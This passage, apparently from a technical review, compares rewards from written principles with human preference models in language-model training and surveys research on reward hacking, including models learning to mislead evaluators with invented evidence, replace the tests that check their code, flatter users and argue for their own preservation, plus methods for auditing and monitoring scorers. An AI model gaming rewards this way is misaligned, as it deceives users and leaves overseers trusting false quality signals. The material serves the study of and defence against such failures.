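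For the magnesium question, a developer could score what the answer includes against specific criteria, and set the reward to zero whenever the judge finds an invented source or harmful advice. Extra facts could then not make up for a dangerous claim. The judge would sometimes reject a good answer, but in Huang and colleagues' game experiments, withholding deserved rewards did less harm than giving undeserved ones.

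## Comparison with human preference labels

A developer who distrusts rewards based on written principles can instead use a preference model trained on people's choices. Policies exploit preference models too, and have done so since at least 2020. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show which kind of reward is harder to exploit, but several studies provide relevant evidence.

### What a preference model learns

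Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer y_w that a labeller chose and the answer y_l that the labeller rejected. Training minimizes the average loss over all labelled pairs, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that y_w wins:

loss = −log P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))))

If the chosen answer's reward is one point higher than the rejected answer's, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is one point lower, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in rewards has size 1 − P, so the second pair changes the model almost three times as much as the first.

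Only differences in reward matter, because adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

Human preference labels record which answer labellers chose, but not why. Suppose 60% of labellers choose the hedged fabrication over the honest answer because its trial of 1,204 patients looks authoritative. The rewards that best fit these choices put the hedged fabrication 0.41 points ahead. A preference model that learns these rewards predicts the labellers' choices correctly, but a policy trained on it will learn to invent trials.

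People rarely score outputs during training, because there are too many. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took labellers thousands of hours, while a single reinforcement learning run can score hundreds of thousands of outputs. Both kinds of reward therefore rely on a model that stands in for someone's judgment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what the developer wants, what human evaluators approve and what the training reward measures. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on a preference model. It is a scorer error if the preference model mispredicts the labellers' choices. When the labellers themselves choose the worse answer, the fault resembles a specification error, and predicting their choices more accurately would not correct it.

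### When optimization goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

They then tested how far they could optimize against an earlier version of their preference model. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' approval fell below what the preference model predicted, and eventually the reward became anti-correlated with human preference.

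They also tested optimization against ROUGE, a word-overlap measure. They used best-of-n selection with ROUGE and with each preference model, and people judged the selected summaries. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the preference models. When both summaries in a comparison came from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with labellers 57% of the time. When both came from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to chance, 50%, while the preference models still agreed 62% of the time. The result favours human labels over word overlap, but ROUGE is far cruder than a judge with a rubric.

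Human labels at every stage of optimization are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a preference model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized against a small model and measured the true score with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score followed two curves:

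Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes the improvement from optimizing and β describes the damage that accumulates. Their values depend on the preference model and its training data. We can illustrate the best-of-n curve with the arbitrary values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
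| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With the small preference model, the best of 60,000 outputs is hardly better than the best of four, although that model would score it much higher. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and the same form held for up to 60,000.

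The decline also rules out one simple explanation. Suppose a preference model's score were true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Then for each extra point of score, expected true quality would rise by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, the developer would get half of the apparent improvement, but quality would never fall. So if quality does fall, the errors are not simple noise of this kind. For example, the preference model may consistently overrate some unusual, bad outputs.

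Larger preference models and more labels both improved the true score, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from the optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't give a better true score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because a model supplied the labels, their curves don't reflect the mistakes human labellers would make.

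### Length, flattery and persuasive errors

Preference models can exaggerate labellers' tastes. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter preference model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model.

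The same preference model did well on a test that many similarity scorers fail. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

Wen and colleagues review two experiments from 2023 with similar side effects. A model trained on a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange wrote longer, worse answers. Another model, trained to be helpful, became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

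Their own experiments tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Rewards came from two preference models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on evaluations made without a time limit. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

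Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
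|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed evaluations | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One invented figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited the "statement and statistics" as the reason for agreeing. Faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen.

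When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people much less often, so the rewards based on human approval probably caused the problem. They compared quality only before and after training, so the study doesn't show whether the problem would have kept growing. The evaluators' time limits also matter, because readers without time limits had established the correct answers. But a developer who checks a few outputs quickly is in much the same position as these evaluators and could wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

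Newer preference models still reward some faults of this kind. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added a flaw while keeping the length and structure. Eight public preference models scored the good answer higher on 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs.

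One of the flaws was the removal of appropriate caveats. The best preference model still scored the cautious original higher in 77.1% of these pairs, but two others did so in only 21.4% and 40.0%. Training a policy on either of those two would probably teach it to sound certain, contrary to the principle "Say when you are unsure". Larger models were not reliably better, since the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

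Liu and colleagues also developed a repair for these preference models, which compute the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in their final layer. They found the directions in that layer that separated hacked answers from good ones in pairs the model had ranked wrongly, and removed those directions from the weights. This raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw they targeted. They didn't train a policy on the original or repaired models, so the benchmark measures errors on fixed answers and not resistance to optimization.

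### When the policy shapes its own labels

Labellers usually compare answers that the policy itself wrote, so the preference model can learn to reward a habit of the policy even if no labeller likes it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they had trained so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not.

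GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the better answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the worse one did. When people labelled answers in the same way, the figures were similar, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the preference model trained on its choices gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-n selection also increased behaviors such as promoting a brand, making sexist claims and arguing for the model's own preservation.

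A reward based on a written principle would not fully prevent the word "AI" from becoming more common. Selecting answers with other preference models, which had no bias towards the word, still made it more common because the better answers contained it. A judge with a good rubric should have the same effect for the same reason. The biased preference model also rewards the word itself, even when the word no longer accompanies a better answer. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias did not grow. They had deliberately linked quality and bias, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models have such a link.

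Preference models also become less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers that people labelled. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, corrected for this without buying new labels. They paused training at intervals and retrained the preference model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy π would be likely to write:

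w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π₀(y_w|x) · π₀(y_l|x)]

Here π₀ is the policy that wrote the labelled answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as π₀ to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. Judged by a larger preference model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way to summarize Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training.

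The reweighting probably caused only part of this improvement. The raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty at each stage so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ordinary training had stalled at a lower level, so the study does test resistance to further optimization, but only with a model in place of human labellers.

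### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of human and AI preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one preference model on human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They then used each preference model to train a copy of the same small policy, and people judged the results.

| Policy trained on | Summaries: wins against the starting model | Helpfulness: wins against the starting model | Harmless answers |
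|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The starting model gave harmless answers 64% of the time. When people directly compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they showed no significant preference for either on summaries or helpfulness. AI labels were thus at least as good as human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimate that they cost less than a tenth as much.

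They also tried direct judging, which uses the language model's ratings as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a preference model that had learned from the same small labeller. One likely reason is that the preference model's training data went out of date as the policy changed. How judgements are turned into a reward can therefore matter as much as who makes them. All of these results measure quality at a fixed point, and the researchers did not continue training to see which reward would fail first.

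He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared two ways for a language model to label a pair of answers, either choosing one or scoring each separately. They tested ten models on pairs for which the human choice was known. Separate scores agreed with the human choice more often for every model and task. The difference varied, and for GPT-4 it was negligible on helpfulness (73.8% against 73.7%) but large on harmlessness (79.1% against 55.6%).

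The researchers then trained policies on both kinds of label, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. On summaries, the policy trained on scores with their own algorithm won 98.3% of comparisons, while the best policy trained on choices won 78.5%. But a policy trained on the same scores with an older algorithm won only 65.9%, so the algorithm mattered more than the form of the label. The researchers reported the best saved version of each policy, which hides any decline after the peak. Neither part of the study measures resistance to further optimization.

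The third comparison, between written criteria and preference models, comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), whose title is its conclusion. The researchers had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. Qwen2.5-7B wrote two answers to each request, and a judge scored both on every item, with help from small programs for items such as word counts. The researchers trained Qwen on the pairs with DPO, treating the higher-scoring answer as the better one. For comparison, they repeated the training with pairs ranked by two leading preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same judge without a checklist.

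| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether answers follow detailed instructions. Skywork did best on the last two, which cover general requests and adjust scores for style or length. Each kind of reward therefore did best on tests that resemble it, and the title overstates the results. The preference models also represent human labels imperfectly, because the public data used to train such models often include AI labels.

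This comparison also measures quality at a fixed point. The policy learned from answers written before training began, so it could not try new exploits and learn from their scores. In early experiments it still exploited the checklists, sometimes by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

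No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy on rewards from written principles and on rewards from human preference labels, with the same amount of optimization, and had people judge the outputs without knowing which reward produced them. Stiennon and colleagues' test of ROUGE is closest, but ROUGE doesn't use a written principle. Roit and colleagues' entailment-trained summarizer beat a human-feedback model on automatic measures of consistency, but no person compared the two.

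### Practical differences between the two rewards

Human labels can reflect standards that nobody wrote down. A labeller who knows that magnesium is dangerous for people with kidney disease can reject the padded answer even if the instructions don't mention kidneys, though one who doesn't know this may choose it because it is more complete. On the safety section of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, Skywork picked the better answer 93.0% of the time, ArmoRM 90.5%, and the checklists 71.4%. The checklists were based on users' requests, and dangerous requests seldom specify that the answer should be safe.

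During training, a policy can get a score for as many outputs as the run allows, whether the scorer is a preference model or a model applying written principles. It has no such access to the human labellers, which should make them harder to exploit than the preference model. Wen and colleagues' results show that this protection is limited, because tricks learned from the training reward also worked on people. Written principles are also easier to exploit if the policy has been exposed to their text, for example because the developer published them, since it can repeat their wording without discovering it by trial and error.

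When the policy changes, a developer with a preference model has to collect new comparisons or correct for the age of the old ones. A judge needs no new labels, and its criteria are easy to vary during training. *RubricArmor* describes a method that drops a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. But judging takes a lot of computing. Scoring the checklist answers took about four days on eight high-end processors, because the judge rated every item 25 times. Five ratings per item took less than half as long and worked nearly as well on two of the three instruction benchmarks, but less reliably on the third.

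Failures are easier to diagnose with written criteria. A model asked for a sentence containing the word "dense" wrote two good ones, which the Skywork reward model scored 33.1 and 8.0. The scores alone don't show why they differ. A judge scored the same answers on a checklist of whether the text contained the word and whether it was a coherent sentence, and gave both about 97 out of 100. Hahm and colleagues had to know what to look for to find their preference model's bias towards the word "AI", and had to write pairs that differed mainly in that word. But written criteria don't help find harm that none of them mentions.

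### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start every run from the same policy and use the same prompts and training algorithm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026) offers a template, though it compares only judges with one another. The researchers trained policies from three shared starting points against several judges, each for 300 steps of GRPO. A comparison with human labels would add a preference model trained on people's choices. It should also include one trained on a judge's choices, because otherwise a difference could come from either who supplied the labels or the use of a preference model.

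Both rewards also have to be optimized by the same amount. Using the same β in the KL penalty would not ensure this, because a preference model's rewards may range over many points while a rubric's lie between 0 and 1. GRPO's rescaling removes this difference, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used GRPO without a KL penalty. Training should continue until quality declines under both rewards. Stopping earlier could favour a reward that improves the policy quickly and then fails over one that improves it slowly but for longer.

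A test for reward exploitation should measure how the gap between reward and quality changes during training, not just its size. A judge that is always too generous creates a large gap from the start, even if the policy never exploits the judge. *Rubric Dropout* therefore checks whether the training judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's during training, since a constant bias in either judge can't make them diverge.

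A run without hacking is also hard to interpret, because the policy may never have tried the trick. In one check, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a judge with a deliberate flaw. A policy that had not been primed to produce the relevant kind of answer wrote only five such answers among 76,800 and never learned to exploit the flaw. A fair test should therefore include some policies that already produce known tricks occasionally, such as invented sources or repeated text, and give each reward the same chance to reinforce them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a report on reward hacking should state the number of independent runs, what counted as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the researchers closed the loophole.

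Finally, people who supplied none of the training labels should compare the policies' outputs without knowing which reward produced them. If people prefer one policy 55% of the time, a study needs about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Comparing the policies at ten stages of training would take about 8,000, roughly an eighth of the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. Each comparison would take longer, however, because evaluators would need time and sources to check every claim. If they had only three minutes per answer, they could favour the policy whose reward had made it better at misleading people.

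## Testing the reward before training and watching it during training

Accuracy on ordinary outputs has been a poor guide to how a scorer behaves as a reward, as the CLIP scorers in the game experiments showed. A better test looks for the mistakes that training can amplify:

1. Write probe outputs of known quality, including tricks that a policy might learn.
2. Score them with exactly the judge prompt, settings and rescaling that training will use.
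3. Calculate how often the scorer accepts each kind of bad output, and how often it prefers the worse of two outputs.
4. Sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy and count how often each trick already occurs.
5. Repair the scorer or the principle where a trick is both common and well rewarded, then repeat the test.

### Probe outputs and selection error

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of probe for a task in which a model explains a decision by naming the facts behind it. Three kinds named exactly the right facts, half of them, or every fact available. The other three gave a decision without reasons, the wrong decision, or only irrelevant facts. For the magnesium question, a developer could use as probes the honest answer, the echo, the two fabrications, the padded answer with the dangerous dose, and a single colon.

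The *false-positive rate* for a trick is the share of prompts on which the scorer accepts it. *Selection error* is the share of probe pairs with different true quality in which the scorer prefers the worse output, with ties counting as half. A perfect scorer has a selection error of 0, and choosing at random gives 0.5 on average.

Three scorers from earlier examples illustrate this. Suppose the honest answer is truly best, the echo is second, and the two fabrications are equally bad. Excluding the tied pair leaves five pairs to compare.

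| Scorer | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the wrong order | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity to the principle | Echo | Honest answer below the echo and below the hedged fabrication | 0.40 |
| Embedding similarity to a reference answer | Honest answer | Echo below both fabrications | 0.40 |
| Credulous judge with a rubric | Honest answer and hedged fabrication, tied | Echo below both fabrications; one tie | 0.50 |

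The credulous judge gets most of its verdicts right but ranks these answers no better than chance. The two embedding scorers have the same selection error, but only one would train the policy to recite the principle. A developer should therefore also check which pairs are in the wrong order, especially those that rank a bad answer above the best one.

Under GRPO, overrating every output equally does no harm, but swapping two outputs can reverse the signs of their advantages.

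### Predicting which flaw the policy will find

A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore combines how often the policy produces a trick with how often the judge accepts it. The product is the trick's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Exposure is the number of times per training step that a trick should earn a reward. It equals N × p × FPR, where N is the number of outputs per step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that contain the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 outputs per step, a trick that appears in 2% of outputs and fools the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. A trick that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common trick first, even though the other is more likely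 to fool the judge when it appears.

The researchers ran nearly the same comparison with two ways of claiming that an answer is correct without giving an answer. They put one claim in 2% of the examples for a short round of fine-tuning and the other in 1%. The fine-tuned model then produced them in 2.1% and 0.6% of its outputs, which gave exposures of 3.3 and 1.4. The policy exploited the claim with the higher exposure first, at step 60. It also exploited that claim first in a second run.

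The main experiment covered 14 tricks and seven judges, which compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct answers. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that trick in 6 of these runs, and frequency alone identified it in 2. A judge's overall accuracy did not reliably predict exploitation either. On hard problems, a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs, while one that was 93.3% accurate was exploited in only one.

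Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of the main runs. Above that level, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. In a single run, exploitation could easily start at half or nearly twice the predicted step.

Blocking the trick that had come to dominate a run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy switched to another. A less exposed trick could also replace the leading one later if the judge accepted it more often. Once the leading trick fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that trick's acceptance rate, so only a trick with a higher rate can still earn a positive advantage. Exposure therefore identifies which trick the policy will exploit first, but not which one it will end up using.

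These results come from a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) and from tricks the researchers planted. Only 19 of the model's 174,760 natural outputs contained any of the 14 tricks. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would reward one about every 36 steps. Other tricks may not need planting. If 5% of a chat model's answers already put a disclaimer before an unsupported claim, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 7.7. But the method covers only tricks that someone has listed. It also needs a definition of "accepted" when the reward is a graded rubric score, and one option is to accept outputs that score above the average for their prompt.

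### Why hard prompts make exploitation more likely

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, seven had exploitation in the run on hard problems, and the other five had none in either run.

GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. If a judge accepts one output in a group of eight, that output's advantage is 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets only 0.5. On a hard prompt, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as the runs did, so they differ slightly from the earlier formula's.)

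Rejected tricks also count. If the judge accepts a share q of all outputs, the average advantage of a trick is proportional to:

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

One trick fools the judge 61% of the time. On hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of outputs, the trick's average reward is 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, so training strongly reinforces it. On easy problems, where they accepted about 64%, its average reward is 0.06 standard deviations below the mean, so training slightly discourages it.

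Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar pattern in a coding task that let the model replace the tests meant to check its program. The model learned to do this in all ten runs on hard problems and in six of ten on easier ones, where it started doing so about 70 steps later.

A developer can reduce the risk by using prompts that the policy already answers fairly well. This is awkward for a principle about admitting uncertainty, because that principle matters for hard questions. The hard questions could stay in the training set if a stricter judge scores the answers.

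### Scorers that overrate and scorers that underrate

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether such an audit predicts the result of training. They needed a task in which a program could calculate the true quality of every output, so they used access rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and where an email is going. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to settle a decision.

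The model's task was to explain a decision. Its true score was mainly the F1 of the features it named, which falls if it leaves out relevant features or adds irrelevant ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty scorers. Its true score before training was 0.73. They call a scorer *optimistic* if it rates outputs too high on average and *pessimistic* if it rates them too low. Where the last column gives two figures, they come from two runs.

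| Scorer used as reward | Selection error | Type | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | – | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats some features as interchangeable | 0.04 | Optimistic | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.07 | Pessimistic | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model judge | 0.09 | Pessimistic | 0.87 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.08 | Pessimistic | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | Pessimistic | 0.68, 0.65 |
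| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.35 | Pessimistic | 0.64 |
| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 0.19 | Optimistic | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 0.21 | Optimistic | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.45 | Optimistic | 0.71 |

The scorer that checks whether the named features settle the decision has an obvious weakness, because naming every feature always settles it. In one run, the model went from naming about six features to between seven and eight. The scorer's average rating reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the added features.

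The scorer that checked only the decision failed differently. Almost every output had the right decision, so the rewards within a group were usually equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The model trained on the language model judge's ratings did about as well as those trained on the exact score. The judge's selection error on the probes was only 0.09, although its ratings averaged 0.884 at the start of training, when the true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. This was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features a short text named, which is much easier than judging honesty.

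The researchers conclude that optimistic scorers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. That figure depends on an adjustment for steps on which the model learned nothing. Without it, the scorer that rewarded padding and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and did almost the same damage, about 0.21 each. The ratings a developer would have seen differed more. Those from the scorer that misread features were below the true score, while those from the scorer that rewarded padding were close to perfect.

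When the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, the general pattern held but the size of the damage changed. Rewarding padding lowered quality by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs, compared with about 0.22 originally. Differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and length of training didn't explain the gap. Optimistic scorers again did more damage after the adjustment, but the ratio could have been anywhere from 1 to about 10. An audit like this can therefore flag a problem, but it can't predict how much quality will fall.

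### When false negatives do more harm

Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school arithmetic in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. This seems to contradict the game experiments, in which undeserved rewards were worse than missing ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that most of the apparent conflicts disappear once random errors are separated from errors a policy can learn to trigger.

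Suppose a scorer accepts bad outputs with probability ρ⁺ and rejects good ones with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what they contain. Good outputs then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and bad ones earn ρ⁺, so the difference between them is:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so training still favours good outputs, though more slowly. Both kinds of error reduce J equally, but their effects in practice can differ somewhat. In one coding experiment with the same J, the version with more false positives ended at 14.6 and the version with more false negatives at 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors.

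Models can often tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered one model's final math score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that depend on the output's content are far more dangerous than errors that don't. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A judge's mistakes about a written principle mostly depend on content, because the same disclaimer or stock phrase tends to fool it repeatedly.

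A strict scorer is therefore usually safer than a generous one. But if it rejects every sampled answer to a prompt, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. To help check whether the scorer is too strict, developers can include good answers with unusual wording among the probes.

### Checking quality at intervals

A test before training uses a fixed set of outputs, but the policy's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The developer therefore needs to keep scoring the policy's current outputs with a reference evaluation.

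Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their panel of judges every 25 steps. *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger judge from a different company every 20 steps. That judge cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge, which made it too expensive to score every training output but affordable for occasional checks. In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a science run, the stronger judge's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

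A peak in the reference score can only be recognised some time after it has passed, so the developer should save the model at every check. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign, especially when the reference score is falling.

The reference evaluation must not share the reward's weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules that happened to favour indiscriminate answers, so the model that had learned to name nearly every feature got the highest F1, 0.78. Reporting its recall (0.97) and precision (0.70) separately showed that it was padding its answers. For the same reason, some checks should compare outputs without the training rubric, and people should read a sample.

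### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write an output, and measured how probable that output would be without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is:

Δ = average of (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)]

Here x is the question, C is the rubric, o is an output that the current policy generated from a prompt containing both, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. The average covers ten outputs for each of 300 prompts.

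Δ is normally negative, because an output written with the rubric is usually less probable without it. Suppose the average log probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, so Δ is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the average with it unchanged, Δ rises to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write such outputs without seeing the rubric.

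In four runs, Δ closely followed the reference panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training, always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. One likely reason is that the policy was learning tricks it would not use when trying to follow the rubric. A developer who can't afford to use strong judges often could therefore save the model regularly, stop training once Δ has not improved for about 100 steps, and have a stronger judge compare the models saved around the peak.

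The gap can't detect an omission in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Searching the training logs

The reward and the reference score show that something is wrong, but not what the policy has learned. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model agent that searches the training logs to find out. The agent sees each prompt, output, score and rubric, but not the bonus that the researchers added to the reward. It compares early outputs with late ones to look for a habit that might explain the rising score, then writes code to count that habit at different training steps and narrow down when it began to spread.

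The researchers tested the agent on the six runs in which their policy had learned to exploit the bonus. Its estimates of the step at which the exploit began were off by a total of 120 steps, including 82 from one run where the exploit spread slowly. A general coding agent based on Claude Opus was off by a total of 274 steps. Monitors that judged outputs one step at a time missed the exploit in three runs, probably because a warm closing line looks harmless until the reader notices that nearly every answer now has one.

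All six runs contained hacking with a single known cause, so the totals don't measure how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would tell several habits apart. A developer can also measure the most likely habits directly. For the honesty principle, these measures include counts of stock disclaimers, nonexistent citations and claims per answer, and the share of questions refused.

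### Monitors that change the reward

A developer can also penalise outputs that a monitor flags as hacking. Wong and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on the coding task, a medical chat task and a biography task. The medical task gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess, and the biography task rewarded extra facts enough that the model could gain by inventing them. The two monitors were a language model judge and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

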